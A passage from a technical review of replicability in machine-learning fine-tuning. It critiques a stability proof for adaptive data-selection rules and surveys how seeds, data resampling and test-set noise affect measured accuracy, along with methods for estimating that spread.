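| Uncertainty-aware curriculum | 8.33 | 74.46 ± 1.82 | 71.11% | 85.12 ± 1.24 | 42.22% |
| Gradient-based | 10.00 | 79.19 ± 2.34 | 82.22% | 85.45 ± 3.67 | 80.26% |

In both settings, failures increase with the listed sensitivity. Gradient-based selection has the highest average accuracy and the worst replicability. After source tuning, it beats uniform weights by 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation of its accuracy is 3.67 points. If its accuracy is roughly normally distributed, about one run in five would score below the average for uniform weights.

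Source tuning raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points. It also lowered the failure rate of five rules, by as much as 29 points for the uncertainty-aware curriculum. For gradient-based selection, the failure rate fell by only two points and the standard deviation increased.

Doubling the batch size to 64 in direct fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points and raised every failure rate. The rate for uniform weights rose from 14.44% to 84.44%, above the rates for importance weighting (77.78%) and confidence sampling (77.89%), so the failure rates no longer followed the order of sensitivity. The theorem cannot explain this because it does not include batch size, and the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training gets smaller with larger batches. Singh and Sorrell suggest that large batches lead to sharp minima, where the model generalizes poorly. A simpler explanation may be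 that some runs did not finish learning, since the larger batches allow only about 280 updates instead of about 560 in the same number of epochs.

### What the proof leaves out

The lemma fails for uniform weights, the simplest rule. These weights don't change when an example is replaced, so Δ_Q = 0, and the theorem gives a failure probability of zero for any n. Uniform weights therefore require about zero examples by the appendix's calculation. Singh and Sorrell reply that initialization, batch order and rounding errors still cause some failures in practice. But two teams that shared all three would still get different models if they trained on different examples.

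The mistake is in the comparison of gradients. Let position j hold the example zⱼ in S and its replacement z′ in the neighbouring training set. At the same model weights w, the gradients of the two weighted losses differ by

Σ_{i≠j} (qᵢ − qᵢ′) ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ) + qⱼ ∇ℓ(w, zⱼ) − qⱼ′ ∇ℓ(w, z′).

The proof compares only the weights, as if position j held the same example in both sets, and concludes that the difference is at most GΔ_Q. It also loses a factor of two, because the absolute changes in weight can add up to 2Δ_Q. With both errors corrected, the length of the difference is at most

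G(2Δ_Q + qⱼ + qⱼ′).

For uniform weights this is 2G/n, the same as in the earlier analysis of plain gradient descent.

The proof also doesn't derive the factor 1/n. Adding up the updates bounds the change in risk by MηEGΔ_Q, which doesn't contain n. The proof then divides this bound by n, citing a "fundamental principle" that each example's influence is proportional to 1/n. The median and the biased coin showed that there is no such principle. In an earlier draft, Singh and Sorrell argue instead that the effect is spread over n training steps, but their calculation also gives a bound without n, and they insert the factor afterwards.

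For some rules, Δ_Q itself supplies the missing factor. Suppose a curriculum ranks examples with a fixed model and trains on the k easiest. If we replace one of these with a very hard example, the next easiest example takes its place. A weight of 1/k moves from one position to another, so Δ_Q = 1/k. When a quarter of 6,000 examples are active, Δ_Q is 1/1,500, or about 0.0007.

This leads to a repaired bound. Suppose that Δ_Q is at most a/n, that no weight exceeds b/n, and that the weights don't depend on the current model. For a smooth convex loss and a low enough learning rate, the part of each update that both runs share does not drive them apart. Each full-gradient update then adds at most 2ηG(a + b)/n to the distance between them, and after E updates

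κ ≤ 2C(a + b).

Uniform weights have a = 0 and b = 1, so the bound on κ is 2C. For the curriculum, a direct calculation shows that the gradient difference is at most 2G/k. While only a quarter of the examples are active, this limit is four times the one for uniform weights, so the bound on κ can be up to four times as large and the required n up to sixteen times as large.

### How adaptive weights can amplify differences

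The repaired bound excludes selection rules that use the current model, the rules for which amplification matters most. Singh and Sorrell's proof adds up the updates as if both runs had the same model weights throughout, but the models differ after the first update that involves the replaced example. They then give different confidences and gradients for the shared examples, so the rule assigns different selection weights, which push the models further apart.

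We can work out the size of this effect for gradient-based selection. Let δ be the distance between the two runs' model weights, and let the loss be β-smooth. Each example's gradient then differs between the runs by at most βδ, and so does its length. Under exponential weights with temperature τ, a change of at most u in every score moves the selection weights by a total variation distance of at most u/(2τ). The different selection weights therefore add at most 2G × βδ/(2τ) = Gβδ/τ to the difference between the two gradients. Apart from the direct effect of the replaced example, one update multiplies the distance by at most

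1 + ηβ(1 + G/τ),

compared with 1 + ηβ for uniform weights. With G = 1 and τ = 0.1, the possible growth rate is eleven times as high. Over 563 full-gradient updates with η = 0.00002 and β = 100, an early difference could grow by a factor of about 3 under uniform weights and about 209,000 under gradient-based weights. These are worst-case limits, and real training may stay far below them. Singh and Sorrell's code also rescales the weights to a fixed range, which this calculation ignores.

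Experiments provide some evidence of the feedback. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) describes a method that trains more often on examples with a high loss. For five images tracked during training, the selection probability fluctuated more once the method was switched on. In Singh and Sorrell's experiments, importance weighting, which depends only on genre, produced almost the same range of weights in every run. Under confidence sampling, which depends on the model, the largest weight varied considerably between runs.

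### The listed sensitivities are not measurements

Δ_Q is a total variation distance, so it cannot exceed 1, yet four of the six listed values are between 5 and 10. They come from approximate formulas: 1/τ for confidence sampling and gradient-based selection, 1/(2λ) for importance weighting, and 0.8 divided by the number of epochs that a curriculum takes to reach the full dataset. 1/τ describes how fast the weights respond to a change in the scores. To get Δ_Q, we would also need to know how much the scores change when one example is replaced. For importance weighting, the derivation gets 1/(nλ) but then changes it to 1/(2λ), which no longer shrinks with n.

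The curriculum's value of 6.67 is also odd because the formula gives it only if the rule reaches the full dataset after 0.12 of an epoch, whereas the pseudocode updates the set of active examples once per epoch.

The earlier draft, which has only the first four rules, lists two-stage sensitivities of 0.066 for importance weighting, 0.25 for confidence sampling and 0.50 for the curriculum. The later version lists sensitivities 9 to 20 times as large, but the same accuracies and failure rates. So the sensitivities can at most be used to rank the rules.

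Singh and Sorrell report that the measured failure rates lie close to their theoretical curve. But they didn't measure C, and the position of the curve depends on it. With 6,000 examples and a tolerance of one point, the theorem gives a bound below 1 only if CΔ_Q is below about 0.47. No single value of C makes the curve both valid and informative for the two-stage results:

- To allow for the 6.67% of failures under importance weighting, C must be at least 0.43. The bound then exceeds 1 for the four more adaptive rules and does not restrict them at all.
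- A C of about 0.05 brings the curve roughly into the range of the failure rates for those four rules, but then the predicted failure probability for importance weighting is practically zero.
- For uniform weights, the predicted probability is zero whatever C is, and the measured rate is 2.22%.

C also does not describe the actual training. The proof assumes one plain gradient update per epoch, three in total, while the experiment made about 560 updates with AdamW.

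### What varied between the runs

The theorem is about two independently drawn training sets. The paper reports ten runs with seeds 42 to 51 and a sample of 6,000 target examples, but it does not say whether each run drew a new sample. If all ten runs used the same examples, the failure rates measure only variation from the seed and do not test the theorem, which covers only the effect of the data. If the seed also controlled the sampling, the rates combine both effects.

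The seed could have a particularly large effect on the curriculum, which ranks examples by their loss under the initial model. In direct fine-tuning, this model has a new final layer with random weights, so the seed partly determines which examples count as easy. After source tuning, the final layer has already learned the task, so the ranking should be more consistent. This may be one reason the curriculum's failure rate fell from 62% to 38%.

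For randomly selected pre-training text, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varies the selection seed and the training seed separately. At the smaller of two scales, the standard deviation of the benchmark score was 0.26 points across selection seeds and 0.41 across training seeds. At the larger scale, the values were 0.45 and 0.09, respectively. Each value comes from only three runs, but the reversal suggests that variation across training seeds is a poor estimate of variation across data samples.

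Some of Singh and Sorrell's numbers also don't fit together. In direct fine-tuning with uniform weights, ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If two of ten values are a distance d apart, the sum of squared deviations from the mean is at least d²/2. Here that sum is 9 × 0.23² = 0.476, so d can be at most 0.98, and no two runs can differ by more than one point. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by 10 instead of 9, at most one pair can. The reported failure rate is 14.44%, which would be 6.5 of the 45 pairs. Since 14.44% is 13 out of 90, the rate may pool comparisons from the two test sets on which each run was evaluated, while the standard deviation describes only one of them. But the rates of 34.74% and 80.26% don't give a whole number of pairs out of either 45 or 90.

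The results for batches of 64 raise a similar question. For uniform weights, the draft reports a standard deviation of 3.06 points and a failure rate of 84.44%. The later version reports the same failure rate but a standard deviation of 1.12 points. If accuracies were normally distributed, we would expect about 82% of pairs to fail with a standard deviation of 3.06 and about 53% with 1.12.

The paper also does not specify which version of the gradient-based rule produced the results. If gradients are unavailable, the pseudocode replaces them with the loss and uses weights of exp(−loss/τ). An example with a high loss usually has a large gradient, so this version favours the examples to which the original rule would give little weight. Such details can matter. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, found that a reversed sign in a widely used implementation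 of another selection method had lowered that method's accuracy by 5.9 points.

Singh and Sorrell acknowledge that they studied one task and one model of 125 million parameters, that larger models may behave differently, and that the constants in their bounds remain abstract. For this task and model, the differences in spread between rules are too large to be chance. With ten runs per rule and roughly normal accuracies, a ratio of about two between standard deviations is statistically significant. In two-stage fine-tuning, the standard deviation under the curriculum is 4.5 times that under uniform weights, and under gradient-based selection it is 17 times as large as under uniform weights. Rules with similar spreads, such as the two kinds of curriculum, can't be ranked with confidence. Source tuning plausibly helps every rule except the gradient-based one, but it requires another 15,000 labelled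 examples, and the experiment did not test whether labelling more target examples would have helped as much.

### Later results on selection and variance

Work on other selection methods partly supports this. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that importance weights make the selected data differ more between runs, an effect that averages out as the sample grows. In *Smart Cuts* (2025), two standard methods for choosing which code to label gave unstable results for models trained to detect vulnerabilities. Leaving out hard-to-learn examples lowered the variance by 15% for one method and 52% for the other.

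Small changes in scores can substantially change which examples a rule with a sharp cutoff selects. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, scored 10,000 examples by how well their gradients aligned with those of a target task and kept the top 1,000. They compared scores based on gradients from two points in training, 40 updates apart. The rankings had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but 10% to 22% of the selected examples changed. Since each selected example has a weight of 1/1,000, this is a total variation distance of 0.10 to 0.22. This distance shows how far selection weights can move when the model changes slightly, but it is not Δ_Q because the training set stayed the same.

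Su and colleagues also retrained models on fixed selections with different seeds. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems changed by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. If accuracy is normally distributed with this spread, two runs on the same selected data would fail to agree within one point 87% of the time. A high failure rate under an adaptive rule may therefore have little to do with selection, unless runs with uniform weights vary much less.

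More adaptive selection does not always make results less replicable. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) tests a method that chooses examples within each batch by comparing their gradients with those of the other examples. In five of eight comparisons, this method had a lower standard deviation over four seeds than every other method, including ordinary training. The paper attributes this to less variable updates. However, four seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

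The accuracy gain that would justify the extra variation is also unreliable. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), random sampling often outperformed selection by difficulty when fine-tuning large language models. Su and colleagues found that keeping the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave accuracy 13 points below random selection, because all of them came from one of the two data sources. When they required equal numbers from both sources and a range of prompt lengths, selecting by the same scores gave accuracy 16 points above random selection.

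*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) also tests this kind of balance. It compares two methods of selecting MultiNLI examples, one of which preserves coverage of groups of examples with similar gradients. The balanced selection was more accurate in all 12 paired runs with independently rebuilt subsets. The ranking of two methods can therefore replicate even if the accuracy of each varies from run to run.

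## How much performance varies in experiments

Singh and Sorrell do not make clear whether each run of their experiment used new training examples. This matters because, in any retraining experiment, the spread in scores depends on whether the training examples, the seed or the test set changed between runs.

### Resampling the data

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources of variation separately on five tasks. Two used images, and two used BERT, one to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and the other to decide whether one text entails another (RTE). The fifth was to predict how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source.

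They varied the data with the bootstrap, drawing each training set with replacement from the one dataset they had and the test set from the examples left over. Resampling the data caused more variance than any other source. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. In a separate experiment, repeating the hyperparameter search 20 times caused about as much variance, on average, as changing the initial weights.

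This seems to show that the choice of training examples matters most. But each bootstrap draw also changes the test set, which adds the binomial noise from the first section. For accuracy p and m questions, its standard deviation is

√( p(1 − p)/m ).

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 277 questions, the size of RTE's validation set, this is 2.8 percentage points. At 82% accuracy on 9,800 questions, about the size of a MultiNLI validation set, it is 0.4 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched their bootstrap results reasonably well on three classification tasks. They concluded that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variance from resampling the data.

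Models' true accuracies could still differ even if the measured standard deviation matches the formula reasonably well. For example, if the measured standard deviation on 277 questions were 3.03 points, 10% above the formula's 2.75, the training sets could contribute √(3.03² − 2.75²), or about 1.3 points. Two teams' true accuracies would then differ by more than one point 57% of the time. So the experiment shows that test-set noise is large, but not that the choice of training examples has little effect.

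### Separating true differences from test-set noise

Jordan found a way to estimate the spread in true accuracy from runs tested on the same examples. In the main experiment, Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The best runs' advantage was mostly luck, since when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

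To derive the estimator, let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets question i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Across runs, the variance of the test error is

Var(test error) = (1/m²) [ Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) ].

The first sum is positive even if all runs are equally good, because different runs miss different questions. The covariances are positive on average only if some runs are worse overall, so that a run that misses one question is more likely to miss others. For two questions drawn independently from D, the expected covariance is exactly the variance of the population risk. Subtracting the first sum and rescaling therefore gives an unbiased estimate:

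σ̂² = (m/(m − 1)) [ Var(test error) − (1/m²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) ].

The estimator assumes that the test questions are independent draws from D, but not that errors are independent or that accuracy is normally distributed. With few runs, the estimate is noisy and can be negative.

On CIFAR-10, independent errors alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149, which implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. For ImageNet, a larger image dataset, Jordan estimated 0.034 points from 1,000 runs. With spreads this small, 95% of pairs of runs would have true accuracies within about 0.09 points of each other. But every run used the same training images, so both results measure only the variation between seeds.

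The small spread also depends on training for long enough and testing on data similar to the training data. When Jordan trained for 4 epochs instead of 64, the true spread on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.52 points. The ImageNet models had a spread of 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, nearly eight times the spread on ordinary photographs.

### True spread in fine-tuning

The same method applies to published fine-tuning results. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds per task. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large (about 350 million) and used LoRA for Llama3.2-3B. They reported the spread in accuracy and how often pairs of runs gave the same prediction. On a two-class task, if pairs of runs disagree on a share d of the questions, the average Var(eᵢ) is d/2, so test-set noise accounts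 for a variance of d/(2m).

The table shows the results of applying Jordan's estimator to their numbers, with a small correction because there were only ten runs. The calculation assumes that they tested on the standard validation sets. All spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Task | Test questions | RoBERTa-large, reported | RoBERTa-large, estimated true | Llama3.2-3B, reported | Llama3.2-3B, estimated true |
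|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.06 | about 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| MRPC | 408 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| RTE | 277 | 1.48 | 0.9 | 3.34 | 3.1 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 7.35 | 7.3 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| COPA | 100 | 16.83 | 16.4 | 5.17 | 4.6 |

Much of the reported spread on the first three tasks is test-set noise, but on BoolQ and COPA it is mostly real, even though COPA has only 100 questions. Ten runs give only rough estimates, but the differences between tasks are far too large to result from this imprecision.

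Bui and colleagues call their measure "variance", but its formula includes a square root, so the values are standard deviations. The same is probably true of the five-seed preprint of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. If so, its lowest and highest values, 0.07 and 18.22, are already in percentage points, and the first section should not have converted them to 0.26 and 4.3 points. The estimates also changed with the number of seeds. For COPA, the spread was 12.83 points with five seeds and 16.83 with ten.

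Bui and colleagues suggest that Llama's spread was smaller on most tasks because LoRA trains few weights. The two models also differ in size, architecture and pre-training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of LoRA.

### Runs that collapse

Most of the largest spreads come from failed runs. Mosbach and colleagues examined such runs in the 24-layer BERT-large. In a failed run on RTE, the training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The gradients were noticeable in the top layers but almost zero in the lower ones, so most of the network hardly learned.

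They traced part of the problem to a missing step in the optimizer. Adam normally scales its early updates by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where t is the step number and β₁ and β₂ control its running averages. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, this factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. The original recipe for fine-tuning BERT left it out, which made the tenth update more than six times as large. Restoring the factor made training more stable, as did a lower learning rate with longer training.

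Small datasets had also seemed to cause failures. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues sampled 1,000 training examples from each of three tasks and fine-tuned with 25 seeds. With three epochs, or about 190 steps, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they instead trained for as many steps as on the full data, no runs failed on two tasks and one failed on the third. Too few steps, rather than too few examples, therefore caused the failures. Stability bounds for gradient descent would suggest the opposite, since most of them get looser with every extra step.

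Fine-tuning still fails often under some settings. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (Bui and Wang, 2026) distinguishes collapsed runs, which give every input the same label, from degenerate runs, whose predictions vary but are still poor. Bui and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on each of six tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 5.3 to 15.7 points and averaged 11.1.

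Bui and Wang attribute this variation to correctly and wrongly classified examples pulling the weights in opposite directions. In one failed run, the two groups' gradients opposed each other at 90% of steps, often strongly. This alone doesn't establish a cause, because the gradients must cancel wherever training comes to rest, including at a good solution. Better evidence is that when they reduced the gradients of the correctly classified examples, the average standard deviation fell to 1.4 points and average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 85.8%.

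The spread also depends on model size, even within one family. Jordan's estimate of 0.21 points for the smaller BERT came from MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. On the same task, 1,000 runs of the larger BERT had an estimated true spread of 2.08 points, or about a hundred times the variance.

### Why one standard deviation is not enough

Collapses often split the results into two groups, and the first section's normal formula can then overestimate or underestimate ρ. On RTE, Bui and Wang report an accuracy of 76.2% with a standard deviation of 15.4 points. Three failures at 53%, roughly the share of the more common label, and seven successes at 86% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation, although no run would be near the mean. In 42% of pairs, one run would fail and the other would succeed, putting them 33 points apart, so ρ would be 42% at a tolerance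 of either 5 or 30 points. The normal formula gives 82% at 5 points and 17% at 30.

An experiment with only a few seeds may also include no failed runs. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three runs and 17% with five. The reported standard deviation could then be below one point despite the 30% failure rate.

The standard deviation of accuracy also doesn't measure changes in individual predictions or inside the network. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) compares it with six other measures for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on three small tasks, using 20 seeds. Three of the six compare predictions: pairwise disagreement, Fleiss' kappa and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among all the models after allowing for chance. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the models assign to the labels,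 so it can detect changes that don't alter the predicted label.

The other three measures compare the networks' internal representations of the same inputs. They can be misleading when runs fail, as 9 to 13 of the 20 runs in each group did at higher learning rates. The weights change less in a failed run, so failed models can resemble each other internally more than successful ones do, and may look stable even though they have learned little.

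How much performance varies also depends on the measure used. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained each of nine kinds of model with 100 seeds on up to three tasks. For BERT on fake-news detection, the standard deviation was 0.9 points for accuracy but 16.3 points for precision, which measures how often positive predictions are right.

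Yuan and Zobel's other results seem to contradict the finding that test-set noise dominates. On a sentiment task, accuracy varied across seeds by 6.5 to 10 points for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, while resampling the test set changed it by only about one point or less. The settings probably explain much of this, because Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model. On a yes-or-no question task, these three models averaged only 61% to 64% accuracy, when always answering "yes" gives about 59%, so many of the runs may have learned very little. On the same task, T5, a more stable model, had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, close to the 1.2 points from resampling the test set.

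### Larger and more recent models

Recent results for larger models range from almost no variation to collapse. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds for ordinary LoRA training on trivia questions, and 1.6 points over four seeds for a more complicated recipe evaluated on the same test questions. Three or four runs are too few to show how often either recipe fails.

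Label errors can make an otherwise stable fine-tuning procedure more likely to collapse. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed 40% of the training labels for a Llama-2 model and compared three further seeds with the same noise. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed, so the difference came from the seed.

Some properties of a model replicate much better than others. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a large model with three seeds, accuracy changed more between seeds than under any change of data or recipe they tried. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Safety scores can also vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from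 fine-tuning each model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, although fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case.

Fine-tuning experiments usually all start from the same pre-trained weights, so they don't show the variation that comes from pre-training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pre-training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both were at the largest size and had spikes in training loss. Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between two runs was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

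*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports more variation for models with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the seed changed only the initial weights and not the data order. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from benchmarks on which a model barely beats guessing.

A confidence interval based only on the test cases leaves out all variation from training. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained several published systems 7 to 10 times on fixed data. Each system combined 5 to 20 networks. When they compared runs of the same system by resampling the test cases, 26 of 174 comparisons (15%) showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Because the training method was identical, the rate should have been 5%.

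### Drawing new training examples

Few experiments draw a new fine-tuning set for each run. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* is an exception, with three independent data draws and eight seeds. More often, the samples overlap. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five models trained on resampled collections of documents had very similar scores, but any two collections shared 81% to 84% of their documents, so the paper treats the spread in scores as a lower limit.

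If each document has a small, separate effect on the score, the variance of the difference between two models is proportional to the share of training documents they don't have in common. Here that share is 16% to 19%, so fully independent collections would produce differences 2.3 to 2.5 times as large. This estimate covers only the part of the spread that comes from the data, and it doesn't hold when documents interact.

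*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares three runs that each completed the last 10% of pre-training for the same 1.6-billion-weight model, using disjoint sets of data. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%. On single benchmarks, the runs differed by up to 1.7 points, some of which is test-set noise. The runs resemble three teams that start from the same model and use separate data, but each run used about 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a typical fine-tuning set contains.

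The choice of examples appears to matter more when there are few labels. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) varied several sources of randomness while accounting for interactions between them. It found that the choice of labelled examples and the data split mattered for most models and tasks. The importance of data order and initialization in fine-tuning depended on the dataset and the model.

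No published experiment on large language models appears to draw independent fine-tuning sets at several sizes and report how the spread in accuracy changes with n. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training:

- *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) trained a very small language model on random subsets and found that variation between runs fell rapidly as the subsets grew.
- *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) used ten random subsamples at sizes from 5 to 100 to classify a language model's responses. Most of the fall in variance came within the first 30 to 50 labelled responses, but the method spreads labels between similar responses and involves no fine-tuning.

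Neither result tests the 1/√n rate that the replicability bound predicts for constant κ. One can't assume a steady decrease, because the variance of Zhan and colleagues' small regression networks sometimes rose before it fell.

Even an apparent effect of training size on average performance can come from a single seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four nested training sets. With the original seed, an error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, a difference of 14 test items out of 1,000. One step of that improvement was statistically significant when judged by the test items alone. Averaged over three new seeds, the error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size.

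### Measured spreads and the replicability bound

The table compares Jordan's estimates of true spread with the bound κ√(ln(2/ρ)/n) for ρ = 0.05 and κ = 1. The third column assumes that accuracies are normally distributed. All values are in percentage points.

| Model and training data | True spread across seeds | 95% of pairs within | Bound for κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 50,000 images | 0.033 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
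| ImageNet classifier, 1.28 million images | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| BERT-base, 3,668 sentence pairs | 0.21 | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| BERT-large, 3,668 sentence pairs | 2.08 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

For the three stable procedures, the bound is about 2 to 9 times as large as the measured difference. In Singh and Sorrell's MultiNLI runs with uniform weights, the ratio is about four. These comparisons are imperfect because the bound applies to runs with new training data and the same seed, while Jordan changed only the seed. If new data added as much variance as new seeds, the ratios in the first three rows would fall to between 1.3 and 7.

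BERT-large's performance varies across seeds alone by more than the 3.2-point bound, so that guarantee could hold only for teams that use the same seed.

The mismatch is much larger with proven values of κ. At κ = 1, guaranteeing the 0.58 points measured for BERT-base takes about 109,000 examples, 30 times as many as the model was trained on. For a frozen network whose final layer can give predictions with 95% confidence, the smallest proven limit on κ was 5.9. This raises the requirement to about 3.8 million examples, roughly 1,000 times as many as the model was trained on, and the guarantee covers only the difference in logistic loss. For accuracy after full fine-tuning, no proof in the preceding sections gives a useful κ, so the only guaranteed limit is the trivial one of 100 points, about 170 times the measured difference.

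Theoretical estimates are closer to measured values for in-context learning, where a language model receives labelled examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, call a prompt length K stable if two independent sets of K examples usually lead to similar output probabilities for the same question. Because measuring this directly takes a lot of computation, they calculate how many examples are needed to cover all directions of a feature space reasonably well. The calculated number was 1.3 to 2.5 times the number at which accuracy levelled off. A correction based on validation data reduced the ratio to between 1.03 and 1.20.

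The comparison is limited because a plateau in accuracy is only a proxy for stability, which Wang and Xia measured directly in fewer cases. Their formal guarantee also covers the feature space, not the model's outputs. Still, their calculation uses properties estimated from the examples, such as how widely the features vary, whereas the replicability bound uses only n and a worst-case κ that must hold for every training set.

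## Estimating and improving replicability with one dataset

A team that wants to know its own ρ usually has only one training set, here of 6,000 examples, and a separate test set. It can still estimate how much performance would vary across fresh samples by retraining on parts of the training set, but each way of doing this relies on assumptions.

### Retraining on parts of the data

Splitting the dataset at random into halves gives two independent training sets of 3,000 examples, so training a model on each half is a small replication experiment. Over many random splits, the share in which the two models' risks differ by more than ε is an unbiased estimate of ρ at n = 3,000. This requires only that the examples are independent. But all the splits reuse the same 6,000 examples, so even a thousand splits don't determine ρ exactly.

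Extending the result to n = 6,000 takes a further assumption. The simplest is that the risk behaves like an average over training examples, so that its variance across fresh training sets of size n is v/n for some constant v. Across random subsets of size m from one dataset of size n, the variance is then

v(1/m − 1/n).

Performance varies more across subsets of one dataset because they are smaller than the full set, but their overlap reduces this variance. Multiplying the variance across random subsets of size m by m/(n − m) gives v/n, the variance across fresh training sets of the full size n. If the subsets don't overlap, the factor is m/n.

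| Training sets made from 6,000 examples | Size of each | Factor for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten disjoint sets | 600 | 0.1 |
| Random halves | 3,000 | 1 |
| Bootstrap samples | 6,000, about 3,800 distinct | about 1 |
| Random 90% subsets | 5,400 | 9 |
| All but one example | 5,999 | 5,999 |

For random halves the two effects cancel exactly, so the spread among models trained on the halves needs no correction to estimate the spread among models trained on fresh sets of 6,000.

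The factor of √9 also multiplies any variation that comes from the seed. If different seeds alone give a standard deviation of 0.2 points, using a new seed for each 90% subset contributes 0.6 points to the estimate, combined with the data part as variances. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was 2.75 points with random 90% subsets and 2.72 from the seed alone. If taken literally, these figures leave a data part of 0.4 points, or 1.2 after multiplying by √9, but a difference of 0.03 points could easily be chance.

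Teams should also keep the number of updates constant. Three epochs on half the data give half as many updates, and Mosbach and colleagues found that too few updates can make runs fail.

A typical bootstrap sample misses about 37% of the 6,000 examples and contains 26% of them at least twice. For an average, the bootstrap gives almost exactly the right variance. But a neural network is trained on only about 3,800 different examples and may memorize the repeated ones, so its accuracy and its spread can both differ from those of a model trained on 6,000 distinct examples. If the team splits off a validation set after drawing the sample, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and validation sets and make the validation score too high. Training on random halves of the dataset avoids these duplicates.

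Bootstrapping the test set keeps the model fixed, so it measures variation due to the choice of test examples, not the training data. In Yuan and Zobel's experiments, this bootstrap showed far less variation than retraining with new seeds.

### The jackknife

The jackknife removes one example at a time and retrains. Write S∖i for the training set without example i. The sum

Σᵢ ( f(S) − f(S∖i) )²

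is an empirical version of the Efron–Stein bound. Averaged over datasets, it equals the bound in the form that removes examples, so on average it is at least as large as the variance of f. No assumption about additive effects is necessary, but a single dataset gives only one value of the sum, which may be far from its average.

Computing the whole sum takes 6,001 training runs. A team can instead estimate it by removing 100 randomly chosen examples, one per run, and multiplying the sum of the resulting squared changes by 60. Measurement noise is a harder problem. Suppose that removing one example changes whether the model is correct on 0.5% of 10,000 test questions, equally often in each direction. Measured accuracy then changes by about 0.07 points per removal even if the true risk stays the same. Over 6,000 removals, this noise alone produces an estimated standard deviation of 5.5 points.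 Removing a tenth of the data at a time takes only ten runs and produces larger changes, but it has the same factor of 9 as the random 90% subsets.

### How much a few runs can tell

If risks are normally distributed, the relative standard error of a standard deviation estimated from r independent runs is about

1/√(2(r − 1)).

The relative standard error of the estimated σ is 24% for ten runs and 35% for five. The uncertainty in ρ, the probability that two runs differ by more than the tolerance, is larger. If ten runs give an estimate of 0.5 points for σ, the 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.91 points, so for a tolerance of one point, ρ could be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

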